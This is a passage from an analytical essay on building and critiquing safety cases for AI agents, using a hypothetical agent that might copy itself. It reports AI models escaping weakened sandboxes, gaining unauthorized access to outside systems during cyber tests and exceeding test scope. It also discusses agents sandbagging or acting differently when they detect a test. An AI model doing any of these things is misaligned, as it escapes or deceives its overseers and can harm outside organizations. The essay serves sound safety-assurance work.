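A sustained exploratory defeater may only remove the reason for believing a claim, without making the claim false. If the testers used an old version of Agent A, their results don't support the claim about the new version, but the new version may still be unable to copy itself. A claim can be "unsupported" either because nobody has finished investigating a defeater or because somebody has and found a real flaw. A reader has to look at the defeater to find out which. An open defeater needs more investigation, while a sustained one calls for a change to the argument, and perhaps to the system.

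For a similar reason, a false sub-claim doesn't make the claim above it false. Suppose the developer argues that Agent A cannot copy itself because it has no internet access. If the agent does have access, the argument fails, but the agent may still be unable to copy itself. Inferring that it can is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

One way to refute a defeater is to aim a second defeater at it or at something that supports it. The second defeater has to raise a different concern, because answering "the claim is false" with "it is false that the claim is false" only restates the original claim.

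Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The top claim, that the light is OK, rests on three sub-claims (that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK) and a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. All four are true, so the top claim is true.

Somebody then attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim, objecting that the three sub-claims are not enough because a part that works now may soon fail. The side-claim immediately becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, even though nobody has investigated the objection yet.

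The investigation splits the defeater into three possibilities: the bulb will soon wear out, the switch will soon fail, or the wiring will soon fail. Any one of them would sustain the defeater. The electrician counters the first with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", supported by evidence that the bulb is an LED. The exact defeater is true, so "the bulb will soon wear out" is false. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so both possibilities remain unsupported. The original defeater is therefore unsupported too, and the top claim stays unsupported.

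The defeater is justified, so the electrician should redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a specified time. The argument then needs one branch about the present and another about the future. The evidence about the bulb goes into the future branch, which still lacks evidence about the switch and the wiring. After revising the case, its authors can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for the next person who has the same doubt.

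### Doubts that stay in a finished case

Authors can't refute or fix every defeater. Those they accept as minor become residual doubts, which then no longer count under the rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, divide these doubts into three kinds according to what may be wrong with the argument.

A deductiveness doubt is a doubt about whether a step in the argument has a gap. For example, engineers may design a system to withstand two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. In Agent A's case, the testers may have tried five routes out of the machine and missed a sixth.

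Evidential doubts, for Bloomfield and Rushby, are mainly about small, systematic weaknesses that affect many pieces of evidence at once. For example, people have to review the alarms raised by code-checking software because some are false. Each decision is probably right, but over hundreds of alarms some will be wrong. The same would apply to people who read the logs of Agent A's tests.

An interior doubt is a doubt that a step may not hold in this case, even though it has no logical gap. For example, the developer of Agent A might argue that an agent that fails with expert help will also fail without it, but give only a weak reason. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a weak justification as a residual doubt in some circumstances, but they require the argument's authors to investigate and eliminate the doubt if somebody suspects that the step is wrong.

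The three kinds of doubt come from a calculation by Bloomfield and Rushby, which shows that the probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of the three kinds. This bound holds only if all the residual doubts have been identified.

Barrett and colleagues tentatively suggest that advanced AI needs a fourth kind, contextual doubt. It covers conditions outside the developer's control that affect whether the system is safe. For instance, somebody might release a free tool that installs AI models on rented computers, which would do the hardest part of the copying for Agent A. The new category overlaps with deductiveness doubt, since a third fault can also come from outside the system. It may still be a useful reminder, because an AI system's surroundings can change a great deal after its developer finishes the safety case.

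Barrett and colleagues also found a difficulty that affects all four kinds. Authors may accept a residual doubt only after assessing its risk, which means judging how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the cyberattack example, the developer watches for new types of attack after deployment because nobody can predict them. The residual doubt is that this monitoring may miss an attack that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues see no convincing way to assess that risk, and suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen harm.

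### "Safe" or "not unsafe"

Assurance 2.0 can also express an eliminative argument. The author attaches the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe", splits the defeater into reasons the system might be unsafe, and refutes each one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this but prefer a positive argument. They describe this as a philosophical preference for establishing that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe.

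Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a statement isn't false doesn't establish that it is true, so a proof has to be constructive. However, they admit that safety cases can't fully meet this standard. Most include a step that goes through a list of hazards, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete, so the step shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They therefore keep ordinary logic, with an informal preference for the positive.

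This admission weakens their position considerably. In ordinary logic, "if the bulb, the switch and the wiring work, the light works" is equivalent to "if the light doesn't work, the bulb, the switch or the wiring is at fault". A positive argument relies on the first statement and an eliminative argument relies on the second, so both arguments fail if a fourth part has been forgotten.

Assurance 2.0's rules treat the two forms differently. Refuting all three possible faults leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, because reasoning steps never pass "false" upward. To get the result "false", the author has to insert another exact defeater, "the light is not faulty", and support it with a positive argument. The notation can therefore express an eliminative argument, but its rules favour a positive one.

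Who will read the case also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar, a colleague, as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, the people who decide whether to deploy a system should get a finished argument without the debate that led to it. Bloomfield and colleagues recognize that evaluators may want to see that debate to check whether the developers considered the other side, so their software tool, Clarissa, can show or hide the defeaters.

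Defenders of the eliminative form argue mainly that it counters confirmation bias. Diemert and colleagues want doubt to be a "first-class citizen" of the argument. The company BlackBerry QNX, describing its own work, reports that the method let its engineers doubt the structure of their argument as well as the evidence, and that this appears to make a case "more honest". Being able to doubt the structure is more an advantage over older notations than over Assurance 2.0, in which a defeater can point to any step.

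A more important difference is that Clarissa treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues tell developers to generate doubts deliberately, but a team that ignores this advice can still produce a tree with every claim marked true. In eliminative argumentation, the same team would have no support for its claim. This is the best reason to prefer the eliminative form, though a careless team could still gain support by listing a few doubts that are easy to eliminate.

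The two methods also differ in how refuting a defeater affects confidence. In Assurance 2.0, the argument returns to the state it was in before anyone raised the defeater, whereas in eliminative argumentation confidence rises. Barrett and colleagues leave open the question of which is right. The answer probably depends on whether people had already considered the defeater. If they had allowed for the possibility that the testers used the wrong version of Agent A, ruling it out should make them more confident than before. If the possibility had never occurred to them, hearing of it should lower their confidence, and ruling it out may do little more than restore it.

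### What the choice changes for a bound claim

"Agent A cannot copy itself" is already a negative claim, so the objection to "not unsafe" doesn't apply to it. Its exact defeater is "Agent A can copy itself", and refuting that establishes the bound directly. This is valid even in intuitionistic logic, where proving "not P" means showing that P leads to a contradiction. The developer can therefore choose between the two forms based on what it knows about the system.

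A positive argument needs reasons why the agent cannot copy itself, and these have to come from the agent's design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure and design that could provide such reasons. They describe an alternative, which is to place a component inside a larger design where it needs little or no trust. This suits a bound on reach. If the agent's weights can leave the machine only through one network connection, and a firewall blocks everything large enough to contain them, the bound follows from facts about the network that engineers can check, regardless of how skilled the agent is.

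For a bound on ability, the developer usually has no comparable facts about the inside of the model, only failed attempts. The eliminative form therefore fits better, because it requires the developer to name the doubts that those attempts remove.

Either way, the developer can save work by looking at how the copying would happen. Agent A would have to obtain its weights, move them to another computer, install them there and keep the copy running. Blocking any one of these stages stops the copying, but the developer has to block every route through that stage. The developer should therefore look for the stage with the fewest routes, and the case must include a side-claim that the list of routes through that stage is complete.

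Suppose a reviewer of the developer's current case for Agent A objects that the testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes. Under Assurance 2.0, the bound is unsupported until somebody refutes this defeater, and running 6,000 ten-minute attempts instead of 60 wouldn't change that. The developer could run longer tests or limit the claim to ten-minute runs. Limiting the claim would take less work, but it wouldn't help a customer who leaves the agent running all weekend.

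## How are defeaters found, and can the list be complete?

Somebody had to think of the ten-minute limit before it could count against Agent A's bound. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both set out what to do with a defeater, but finding one still depends on people looking in the right place. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) reviews published methods and concludes that most need a lot of manual work and expertise, which is one reason researchers have begun to try using language models to find defeaters.

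### Searching the argument and the system

The most direct way to find defeaters is to question every claim, item of evidence and inference in turn. This tends to catch doubts about things the argument already mentions, but is less effective at finding problems that affect several parts at once. If one engineer wrote Agent A's test tasks, the script that scored them and the program that displays the logs, a single misunderstanding could introduce errors into all three, although each might look sound on its own.

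Problems can also arise from the combination of two safety cases. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking that separate cases make compatible assumptions. For example, the team responsible for Agent A may assume that the network blocks large uploads, while the network team assumes that no program on the machine will attempt one.

Another method is to write down a side-claim wherever a step depends on a complete list. This doesn't find the missing item, but it helps a critic see where to look for one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) do this in the safety-case templates for autonomous systems that they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Their template for hazard analysis includes a claim that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, alongside claims that the analysts used an appropriate process and had suitable qualifications and experience. A critic who can't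 name a missing hazard may still be able to challenge the claim about experience, for example by showing that nobody on the team had ever run a cloud network.

Neither method helps much with things the argument leaves out. To find those, engineers can do a hazard analysis, which starts from a model of the whole system, including its parts, their connections and its operators. The analysis can work backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it (fault tree analysis) or forwards from the failure of each part to its consequences (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis).

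Suppose engineers imagine a copy of Agent A running on a second computer and work backwards to how its weights could have got there. Their model of the system includes a backup service that copies the agent's disk to another data centre every night, so the agent would only have to start the copied weights there. Somebody reading the results of the 60 tests would be unlikely to think of the backup service. The engineers would miss it too if they had modelled only the agent and its tools.

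### Checklists and taxonomies

Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of 19 questions for developers who argue that a model can't help people carry out cyberattacks. Four questions are about faulty reasoning, six about uncertainty about the future, three about interactions that the case may have left out, and six about cognitive biases.

Each question comes with an example. For circular reasoning, a developer notices that a test cited as evidence that a model lacks an ability was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it. For equivocation, the word "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down. For confirmation bias, a developer realizes that the task it chose for testing a model was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one, since a model that fails a very hard task may still be able to do harm.

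Some of the questions are more useful than others. One is whether a word changes meaning, which a reviewer can check by reading the case. Another is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, but a developer can truthfully answer yes without having found anything.

A second aid is a taxonomy of defeaters drawn from published safety cases. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. After adding their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers labelled the defeaters independently, and the team then merged the labels into seven categories.

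| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | "The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy" |
| Contextual | Unexpectedly strong wind drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
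| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The first category is the most detailed, with 18 types of fallacy that Gohar and colleagues took from an earlier taxonomy. One is hasty generalization, as when somebody concludes from two one-minute flights that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight. Agent A's developer makes the same mistake with its ten-minute attempts, so a reviewer who worked through this list would have had a good chance of noticing the limit.

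The last category is less useful for searching because it includes "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has identified and that a reviewer therefore can't look for. Six safety arguments are also a small sample, and they concern physical machines such as drones, not AI agents. Gohar and colleagues warn that a taxonomy based on past cases may reinforce familiar patterns and make people who stick to its categories less creative.

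Khakzad Shahandashti instead divides the subject into four kinds of uncertainty: randomness, lack of knowledge, the unforeseen, and flaws in the argument. Either classification may remind a reviewer of a defeater they had overlooked, but a developer who has found defeaters in all seven of Gohar's categories hasn't shown that no other category exists.

### Separate teams for building and attacking

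To counter confirmation bias, Barrett and colleagues recommend giving someone other than the developer the goal of finding flaws in the safety case. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible for one side because a prosecutor will argue for the other. The two sides' opposite biases should largely correct each other.

One proposal is for the developer to put the safety case through several rounds of criticism and revise it after each one. The developer first assembles a team with varied backgrounds, which for a case about cyberattacks would include security experts, safety engineers and AI researchers. The team criticizes its own argument, partly through a pre-mortem, in which the members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. Experts from elsewhere in the company then look for further defeaters, followed by outsiders.

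A pre-mortem can help because somebody who is reluctant to say that the case is wrong may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure. But the explanations still come from the people who built the case, so they may miss problems those people don't know about.

Outsiders may know things that insiders don't. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to an inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

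The comparison with a courtroom has limits, though. Opposite biases may cancel out, but if the developer and its critics learned about AI agents from the same papers, they may all overlook the backup service. A prosecutor can also compel people to hand over evidence, whereas an outside reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to show.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues presented parts of their templates at two defeater workshops with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany. They also suggest writing a counter-case, a structured argument against the claim.

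### Defeater Cards

A defeater recorded as one vague sentence is of little use to later reviewers. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card on which authors must explain how the failure would happen and how much it would matter.

They based the card on 46 papers, mostly about safety cases but some about documenting AI models or software design. Two team members coded the papers independently. The team then combined the results with its own experience to produce 16 criteria, such as recording who found a defeater and what risk remains after mitigation, and grouped them under six questions that journalists traditionally ask. A card also has an identifier, a type, a version, a date and a status. A card for Agent A's ten-minute limit might read as follows.

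| Question | Fields on the card | Possible entry for Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Affected part of the argument, description, source | The step from "60 attempts failed" to "cannot copy itself". Testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes. An outside review raised the doubt. |
| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Customers run the agent for days. The doubt assumes that the agent can make progress over longer periods. High severity. |
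| Who? | People's expertise, automated tools | A reviewer with experience of cloud security. No automated tools. |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Any run longer than ten minutes. Every weekend. After deployment. |
| Where? | Component, conditions of use | The agent and its tools, running unattended. |
| How? | Mitigation and monitoring, reliability, limitations, residual risk | Repeat the attempts with two-day runs. These cost more, so there will be fewer of them. Runs of a week remain untested. |

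Filling in such a card can reveal mistakes in the response to a defeater. One published example is about a drone that uses radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists radar clutter as one possible cause, but the mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may reduce glare but does nothing about radar clutter. A reviewer can easily spot the mismatch because the cause and the mitigation are on the same page.

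Gohar and colleagues have published 14 worked cards, two in the paper and 12 in an open repository. They haven't yet tested with users whether the cards improve safety cases. They acknowledge that cards won't prevent what they call defeater hacking, in which developers leave out serious defeaters or list mostly trivial ones to make a case look robust. The cards may even make this harder to notice, because a reader sees how thorough each card is but not what is missing from the set.

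### Unconceived alternatives

Every list of defeaters is itself open to the defeater "unless some reason has been missed". A developer can remove this defeater by adding a catch-all. For instance, Agent A's weights leave the machine either through the network or in some other way. This list is complete by definition, but "some other way" covers everything the developer hasn't thought of, so eliminating it is as hard as completing the original list. The developer makes progress only if some fact limits the possibilities, such as the machine having exactly two network connections and no other ports.

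Scientists have the same problem when they choose between explanations. The encyclopedia article *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and being aggressive in the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may like the games, or a third factor, such as bullying or neglect, may cause both. A researcher who considered only the first two explanations and ruled out the second would wrongly conclude that the games cause the aggression.

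The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem doubted that physicists could avoid this kind of mistake. He asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*).

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford made a historical argument for this worry. According to Stanford, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the theory they accepted. Most of the evidence that nineteenth-century physicists had for Newton's theory of gravity, for example, fits Einstein's theory just as well, but nobody had thought of that theory yet. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Eliminating rival explanations is reliable only when people have good reason to think they have considered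 all the plausible ones, and in fundamental science the historical record suggests that they haven't.

Stanford concedes that elimination often works well in everyday life. Someone who has searched everywhere else they have been may reasonably conclude that their lost keys are in the car. The article *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear which fields the problem applies to. The field matters for safety cases too. Engineers have watched people use keypads for decades and know most of the ways this goes wrong. AI agents that run unattended are new, and their developers are probably closer to the position of the nineteenth-century physicists.

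Stanford's argument also applies somewhat differently to defeaters than to theories. A scientist needs the true theory to be among the candidates, so a single unconceived rival can mean that the accepted theory is wrong. A missed defeater, however, may be harmless. If Agent A's developer overlooked a route out of the machine that the agent could never use, the bound would still hold, though the developer would have weaker grounds for believing it than the list suggests.

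### When a failed search raises confidence

If reviewers search hard for another defeater and find none, that seems to be a reason to trust the list. Philosophers have studied the corresponding argument in science. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass. They had not observed it directly, but they had looked for other explanations and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it.

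Dawid and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory (F) raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate (T), meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. In symbols, P(T | F) > P(T). Their proof also uses the number of alternatives that actually exist (Y) and the difficulty of finding them (D).

For a safety case, T can stand for "the bound holds", Y for the number of serious defeaters that the developer has missed, and F for "the reviewers found no more defeaters". The conditions then become:

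1. Somebody who already knew how many defeaters the developer had missed would learn nothing more about the bound from the failed search.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of missed defeaters.
3. A larger number of missed defeaters never makes the search more likely to fail, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
4. A larger number of missed defeaters never makes the bound more likely to hold.
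5. There are two possible numbers of missed defeaters for which the smaller number makes the bound more likely to hold and, at some level of difficulty, makes the search more likely to fail.

The fifth condition excludes searches that could not have succeeded. If the reviewers had an afternoon and no access to the network diagram, they might have found nothing whether or not the developer had missed something, so their failure would not be evidence. The condition also excludes people who are certain how many alternatives there are. Dawid and colleagues show that even someone who thinks there may be infinitely many has to accept the argument, unless they are certain that there are.

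The second condition is doubtful for AI systems. A more complicated agent probably has more defeaters that its developer has missed, and they are probably harder to find. The result may still apply, because *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this condition.

The theorem shows that confidence should rise, but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports the conclusion that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. To illustrate this with invented numbers for Agent A, suppose that before the review there is a 50% chance that the developer has missed a serious defeater. Suppose also that there is, independently, a 50% chance that any such defeater is beyond the reviewers' ability to find. Otherwise, they have an 80% chance of finding a missed defeater.

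The reviewers find nothing, which had a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The chance that the developer has missed nothing rises from 50% to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. But by the same calculation, the chance that the problem is beyond the reviewers also rises from 50% to 62.5%. If everybody had known from the start that the reviewers were capable of handling the problem, the chance that the developer has missed nothing would have risen to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

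A developer who wants credit for a search that found no defeaters therefore needs evidence that the reviewers could have found them. Some of that evidence might come from the reviewers' track record. Dawid and colleagues suggest that when theories in a research programme keep making successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the next theory. Dawid later argues in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the prior probabilities needed for a strong argument of this kind are plausible in a successful field.

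The equivalent for safety cases would be a record of how often accidents or later reviews exposed defeaters that earlier lists had missed. Industries with decades of safety cases could compile one. Frontier AI developers have written safety cases only since 2024, and their systems change so quickly that a good record with one model may be weak evidence about the next.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

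Reviewers can also use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defeaters they have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some deer, then later catch more and see how many have marks. If most do, the population is probably small.

Suppose two people review Agent A's case separately. One finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer also found half of all the defeaters, the total is 2 × 10 = 20. In general, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defeaters the two reviewers found and m is the number they have in common. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defeaters, so about 4 are still missing.

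This works only if the reviewers search independently. Suppose they trained together, think alike and have 9 defeaters in common instead of 6. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, and their combined lists already contain 13. They then seem to have found everything, but the overlap may only reflect their shared habits. If the reviewers instead specialize, with one looking mainly at the network and the other mainly at the model, they may have only 2 defeaters in common, and the estimate rises to 60.

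The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers never meet, because some defeaters are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 defeaters. Ten are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each of them. The other 30 are subtle, and the chance is 10%. On average, each reviewer will find 9 obvious defeaters and 3 subtle ones. They will have about 8.4 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate comes to 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, which is less than half the real number. The two lists together contain about 16 defeaters, so the reviewers would think they had missed one or two when they had missed about 24.

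Software engineers have tried the method on real documents. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspections, where several people read the same document for mistakes, to 1992. Earlier, in the early 1970s, Harlan Mills planted artificial defects in programs and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Others objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Planted defeaters would probably have the same problem, but a few in Agent A's case would at least expose inattentive reviewers.

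*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested how accurate the estimates are. It used data from two experiments in which software professionals at NASA looked for defects in requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers combined the inspectors' results into every possible team of two to six people and compared six formulas, most of which allow for differences between inspectors or between defects.

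The formulas generally underestimated the total number of defects. Briand and colleagues considered a formula accurate enough to be useful if its typical error was within 20% and it produced no extreme outliers. No formula met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best formula's estimate was typically 27% below the real total. For four or more, they recommend a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

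Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the number of defects because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. That correction would be hard to copy for AI safety cases, since nobody knows how many defeaters the earlier cases had.

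Defeaters are also harder to count than software defects. In the NASA experiments, two people merged the inspectors' lists so that different descriptions of one defect counted only once. Whether two descriptions refer to the same defeater can be a matter of opinion, as it was with the keypad's two open doubts, and the choice affects how much the reviewers' lists overlap and therefore the estimate. Reviewers may also list doubts that turn out to be groundless.

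The way companies organize reviews can make it impossible to estimate how many defeaters were missed. In the process that Barrett and colleagues propose, each new group looks for defeaters beyond those already found, and the developer revises the case between rounds. This avoids duplicated work, but the estimate depends on how often reviewers find the same defeaters. A developer that wants an estimate should have at least four people review the same version of the case and write down their defeaters before they compare notes. Defeater Cards could help, since they have fields for how each defeater was found and the expertise of the people who found it.

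Even then, the estimate covers only defeaters that the reviewers had some chance of finding. If nobody can yet conceive of a way for Agent A to copy itself, that defeater will be missing from every list and won't affect the overlap. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. A high estimate is more useful because it gives the developer a good reason to keep looking, particularly if the reviewers have similar backgrounds and would be expected to agree.

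## Which defeaters face a bound that rests on testing?

Tests of very different AI systems can mislead people in the same ways, so a reviewer of Agent A's case can start with those. The list below applies them to Agent A's 60 failed attempts. They are roughly in the order a reviewer should check them, since there is little point in asking for more attempts if the testers ran the wrong system.

| | Defeater | Type | Evidence that would eliminate it |
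|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A has already copied itself and nobody noticed | Rebutting | A search of its logs from training, testing and use |
| 2 | "Copy itself" and "keep running" are vague | Undercutting | Written definitions that settle borderline cases before the tests |
| 3 | The testers ran a different system from the one customers use | Undermining | Matching records of both configurations |
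| 4 | A fault in the test set-up or the scoring corrupted the results | Undermining | Staged successes that the scoring catches, and outside checks of the set-up |
| 5 | All 60 attempts share one flaw | Undermining or undercutting, depending on the flaw | The same result from tests that another team built separately |
| 6 | The tasks do not represent the ability | Undercutting | An argument that no copy can succeed without the skills in the tasks |
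| 7 | The testers did not bring out the agent's full ability | Undercutting | Much more effort, including training, that brings no improvement |
| 8 | The agent failed on purpose | Undercutting | Continued failure after training that would have brought out the ability |
| 9 | The agent acted differently because it recognized a test | Undercutting | The same behaviour with and without signs of a test |
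| 10 | There were too few attempts | Undercutting | Enough attempts for the success rate that the claim allows |
| 11 | Tools, memory, further training or other agents add ability later | Undercutting | New tests after each change, or earlier tests with a wide margin |

Most of these defeaters are undercutting, so checking the accuracy of the test log again would not eliminate them.

### Searching for an earlier breach

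Agent A's training, earlier tests and use inside the company all produced logs. One successful copy recorded in any of these logs would refute the bound, whatever happened in the 60 attempts.

Anthropic did a similar search in 2026, for a different kind of breach. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. In August, staff came across the set while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident, from January, in it.

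Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A developer can therefore act on this defeater today, at least if it has kept its logs. But the search has to suit the bound. Public addresses are a good sign that a model has reached the internet, but a copy of Agent A on another machine in the company's own network might not leave any in the logs.

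### What the claim covers

If testers disagree about what counts as a copy, they will disagree about whether Agent A has made one. Agent A might move its weights to a second computer without starting them, or start a copy that crashes after a minute. It might also use its developer's service to open another session of itself. The developer can decide in advance how to score each of these cases, and can have two people separately score a sample of the attempts. This takes little effort and no new science, so the developer has little excuse for leaving the defeater open.

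Published tests don't always state what result would have crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with another Claude model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have reached it. Without that number, a reader can't tell how close the model came.

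A model's name doesn't identify the system either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, adds that when Fable's safeguards block a request, the customer gets an answer from another model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Similarly, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that it was unclear whether "the AI model" in that safety case included tools and memory.

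Some differences between the tested and deployed systems don't undermine the test result. If testers switch off a safeguard that customers will have, and Agent A still can't copy itself, then it probably can't with the safeguard on either. A difference matters when the tested system was weaker or better behaved than the deployed one.

Small changes in deployment can have large effects on an agent's behaviour. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up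 to 96%, which would take a rate of 1 in 3 down to 1 in 75. If Agent A's testers put such a description in the prompt and a customer leaves it out, the tests will poorly predict how the customer's agent behaves.

A developer can easily check that the files it ships match the ones it tested by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, the prompts and the list of tools. Matching the test setting to the one where the system will be used is harder, because customers connect agents to networks the developer has never seen.

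### Faults in the test set-up

In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it was on the open internet. The opposite mistake could make Agent A look safer than it is. If an unnoticed setting blocked all outgoing traffic, all 60 attempts would fail even if the agent were able to copy itself.

Staged successes can expose this. An engineer inside the test environment copies the agent to another computer by hand, to see whether the network allows it and whether the scoring script records it. Even if the script catches 20 staged copies out of 20, it could miss up to about 14% of such copies (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Staged copies may also be easier to detect than real ones, and people have raised the same objection to planted software defects.

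The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to repair its own test set-up in 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

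AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes since the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a closed environment is safer but may leave out routes that exist in real use.

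A single flaw can also affect every test. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Agent A's 60 attempts might share a faulty script or be less varied than they look. Suppose the testers ran six set-ups ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing within a set-up. They would then have only six independent results, and the 95% upper limit on the success rate would rise from about 5% to 39%.

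The remedy is a second set of tests by people who haven't seen the first. Some frontier models get this because AISI tests them before release, in addition to any testing by the developer. The second set helps less if both teams use the same published tasks or the same contractor.

### Whether the tasks represent the ability

Testers usually give an AI system proxy tasks instead of asking it to do the dangerous task itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy supports a claim of inability only if success on the proxy is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If the system could do the dangerous task another way, its failure on the proxy isn't evidence that it can't.

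For example, Agent A's testers might ask it to break into a locked server that holds its weights. It fails 60 times. But the nightly backup service already copies the weights to another data centre, and an agent could use this route without breaking into anything.

Two results from November 2026 suggest how test tasks can fall short. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Ten-minute tests would not have revealed that ability, and may not reveal Agent A's either. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's claim that, in an unnamed security firm's comparison, one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by all the other frontier models the firm had tested. A list of routes drawn up with the help of last year's models may therefore omit some that the newest model would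 find.

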